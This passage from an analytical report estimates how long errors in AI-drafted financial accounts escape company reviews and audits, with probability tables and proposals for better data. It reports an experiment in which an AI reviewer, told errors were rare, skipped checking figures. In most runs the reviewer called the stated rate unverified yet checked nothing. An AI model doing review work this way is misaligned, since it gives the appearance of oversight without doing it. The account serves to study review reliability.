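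In this model, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate, and weighs the effort of checking against the harm of a missed error, spends less time checking as the AI improves. The share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to deal with later and a found one takes ten minutes to fix, lowering the AI's error rate from 30% to 3% raises the chance that any given error gets past the reviewer from about 3% to about 28%. Better AI could therefore make fewer errors, but each might go undetected for longer.

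Errors are more likely to go undetected when a reviewer trusts the work too much. Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from companies' quarterly reports. Errors appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer's instructions gave this rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

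The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it checked a line that exposed it, so the whole loss came from failing to check those lines. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was a single AI model following costs written into its prompt, and a lookup could settle the errors it was given. Human reviewers may behave differently, and judgment errors are harder to expose this way.

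Measured detection rates for a single review vary widely. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI models the same 45 completed workpapers to review, of which 32 contained faults. The best reviewer reduced the number of faulty workpapers by 15, or 47%, and the three weakest each reduced it by two, or 6%. These are net figures, because some workpapers scored lower after review.

In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010), students inspected projected income statements that other students had built. The inspectors found 69% of execution errors, such as mistyped formulas, and 48% of planning errors, where the builder had the wrong idea from the start. There were only 16 execution errors, so the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. Professionals should be better than students at finding both kinds.

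### Three errors in the calendar of checks

The calendar can be used to estimate how long three of the errors described earlier would survive: the mis-added schedule, the misread rule (the pre-2018 treatment of a trademark) and the missing $18 million allowance.

Misread instructions and poor professional judgment matter more for strong AI systems. Poeltl and colleagues attributed 85% of the wrong results from Claude and GPT agents to these two causes and only 13% to building or delivering the spreadsheet.

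All three companies have a December year-end. Each company's review and the first audit take place before the annual report comes out, usually in February. Three quarterly reviews, the tax return and the next year-end review and audit follow before the second annual report. The table treats those later checks as one yearly round.

Every number in the table is an assumption, with a range in brackets. The first three rows apply only to errors that the checks could find.

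| Assumption | Mis-added schedule | Misread rule | Missing $18m allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company review finds it | 95% (90–99%) | 40% (20–60%) | 30% (10–50%) |
| First audit finds it | 70% (50–90%) | 50% (30–70%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Each later year finds it | 90% (80–95%) | 45% (37–55%) | 35% (20–55%) |
| Invisible to every check (q) | 0% | 15% (7–30%) | 30% (10–67%) |

The 95% is plausible because three separate routine checks can catch the mis-added schedule. If each caught 69% of such errors, as the students did, together they would catch 97%. The company's reviewer is slightly less likely to catch the misread rule than the students were to catch planning errors, and the auditor is slightly more likely.

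The missing allowance has lower rates because it is an omission. Its later-year rate could be as low as 20%, since neither the tax return nor a comparison with last year's allowance would reveal it. For both judgment errors, the later-year rate is lower than the combined rate before publication, because people are less likely to question reasoning that was accepted last year. The upper limit of 55% comes from the restatement record.

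For the missing allowance, the chance of reaching the first annual report is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 59%

Three more yearly rounds, each letting through 65% of the visible errors, bring it to the fourth annual report:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.65³ = 38%

The same calculation gives the chance that each error is still uncorrected at three points in time. Each range runs from the result with every assumption at its most favorable value to the result with every assumption at its least favorable value.

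| Error | First annual report | Second annual report | Fourth annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-added schedule | 1.5% (0.1–5%) | 0.2% (0–1%) | Under 0.1% |
| Misread rule | 41% (18–69%) | 29% (12–55%) | 19% (8–40%) |
| Missing $18m allowance | 59% (28–91%) | 49% (18–86%) | 38% (12–79%) |

A company would almost certainly catch the mis-added schedule before publication, and if not, probably within a year. Of the misread rules that reach the first annual report, about half would still be uncorrected in the fourth, three years later. Of the published missing allowances, 64% would still be uncorrected by then, and these checks would never find about half of all those published.

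That last result depends almost entirely on setting q at 30%. It also leaves out events outside the annual cycle, such as the subsidiary being sold, which could expose the error, or closed, which could hide it.

### The assumption that matters most

The next table shows how the estimate for the missing allowance changes when one assumption varies and the others stay at their central values. The starting point is the 38% chance that the error reaches the fourth annual report undetected.

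| Assumption changed | Least favorable value | Most favorable value | Chance of reaching the fourth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible share (q) | 67% | 10% | 71% to 20% |
| Each later year finds it | 20% | 55% | 45% to 33% |
| First audit finds it | 20% | 60% | 41% to 35% |
| Company review finds it | 10% | 50% | 40% to 36% |

The invisible share changes the estimate by about 50 percentage points, and no other input changes it by more than 12. It is also the input with the least evidence, and it can't be estimated from restatement data.

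q depends on the checks as well as the error, so a company can lower it. Suppose the group asks an adviser in the subsidiary's country whether the losses are usable, and the adviser finds half of all missing allowances, including those the other checks can't detect. The chance that the error reaches the fourth annual report would then fall from 38% to 19%. Doubling the later rounds of ordinary checks from three to six would only lower it to 32%, and would take another three years.

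### Data that could replace the assumptions

The most direct test would be to plant known errors in copies of real provisions and send them through a company's normal review and audit procedures. Sixty planted errors would be enough to estimate a detection rate of 55% to within about 13 percentage points, and getting within 5 points would take about 380. The same errors would have to go through every check, because testing each check on a separate batch would give each pₖ but not the share of errors that gets past all the checks.

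The choice of errors matters as much as the number. Aurigemma and Panko warn that people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define. They studied spreadsheets containing errors that students had made naturally, and 84% of the errors they could classify were planning errors. Two spreadsheet-checking programs caught almost none of the natural errors, although similar programs had done well on planted ones. Misjudgments that companies have already had to correct, with the names and amounts changed, would be a better source of errors to plant.

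The test should also include correct provisions, because a reviewer that flags nearly everything would have an excellent detection rate but be useless. In *FinVerBench*, nine of 14 complete runs with AI models flagged at least 95% of clean financial statements as wrong when the prompt listed relationships to check. Detection can also depend on how figures are presented. One model with no false alarms found every planted error when the statements showed unrounded figures, but only 79% when they showed rounded ones.

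Restatement records could supply the later-year rates if companies also disclosed whether AI prepared the figure, whether the error was one of arithmetic or judgment, when they first published the wrong accounts, and which check found the error. After a few years, researchers could calculate separate rates for AI and human errors instead of using a rate from 2000 to 2013.

To estimate q, someone would have to re-examine figures that nobody has questioned. Independent experts could take a random sample of old valuation allowances, review each subsidiary's own prospects and the local law, and work out what the company should have recorded given what it could have known then. Under a rule that Lijo uses for AI drafts, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen allowances would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such allowances were wrong. If the experts found wrong allowances, they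 could count how many audits each had already passed.
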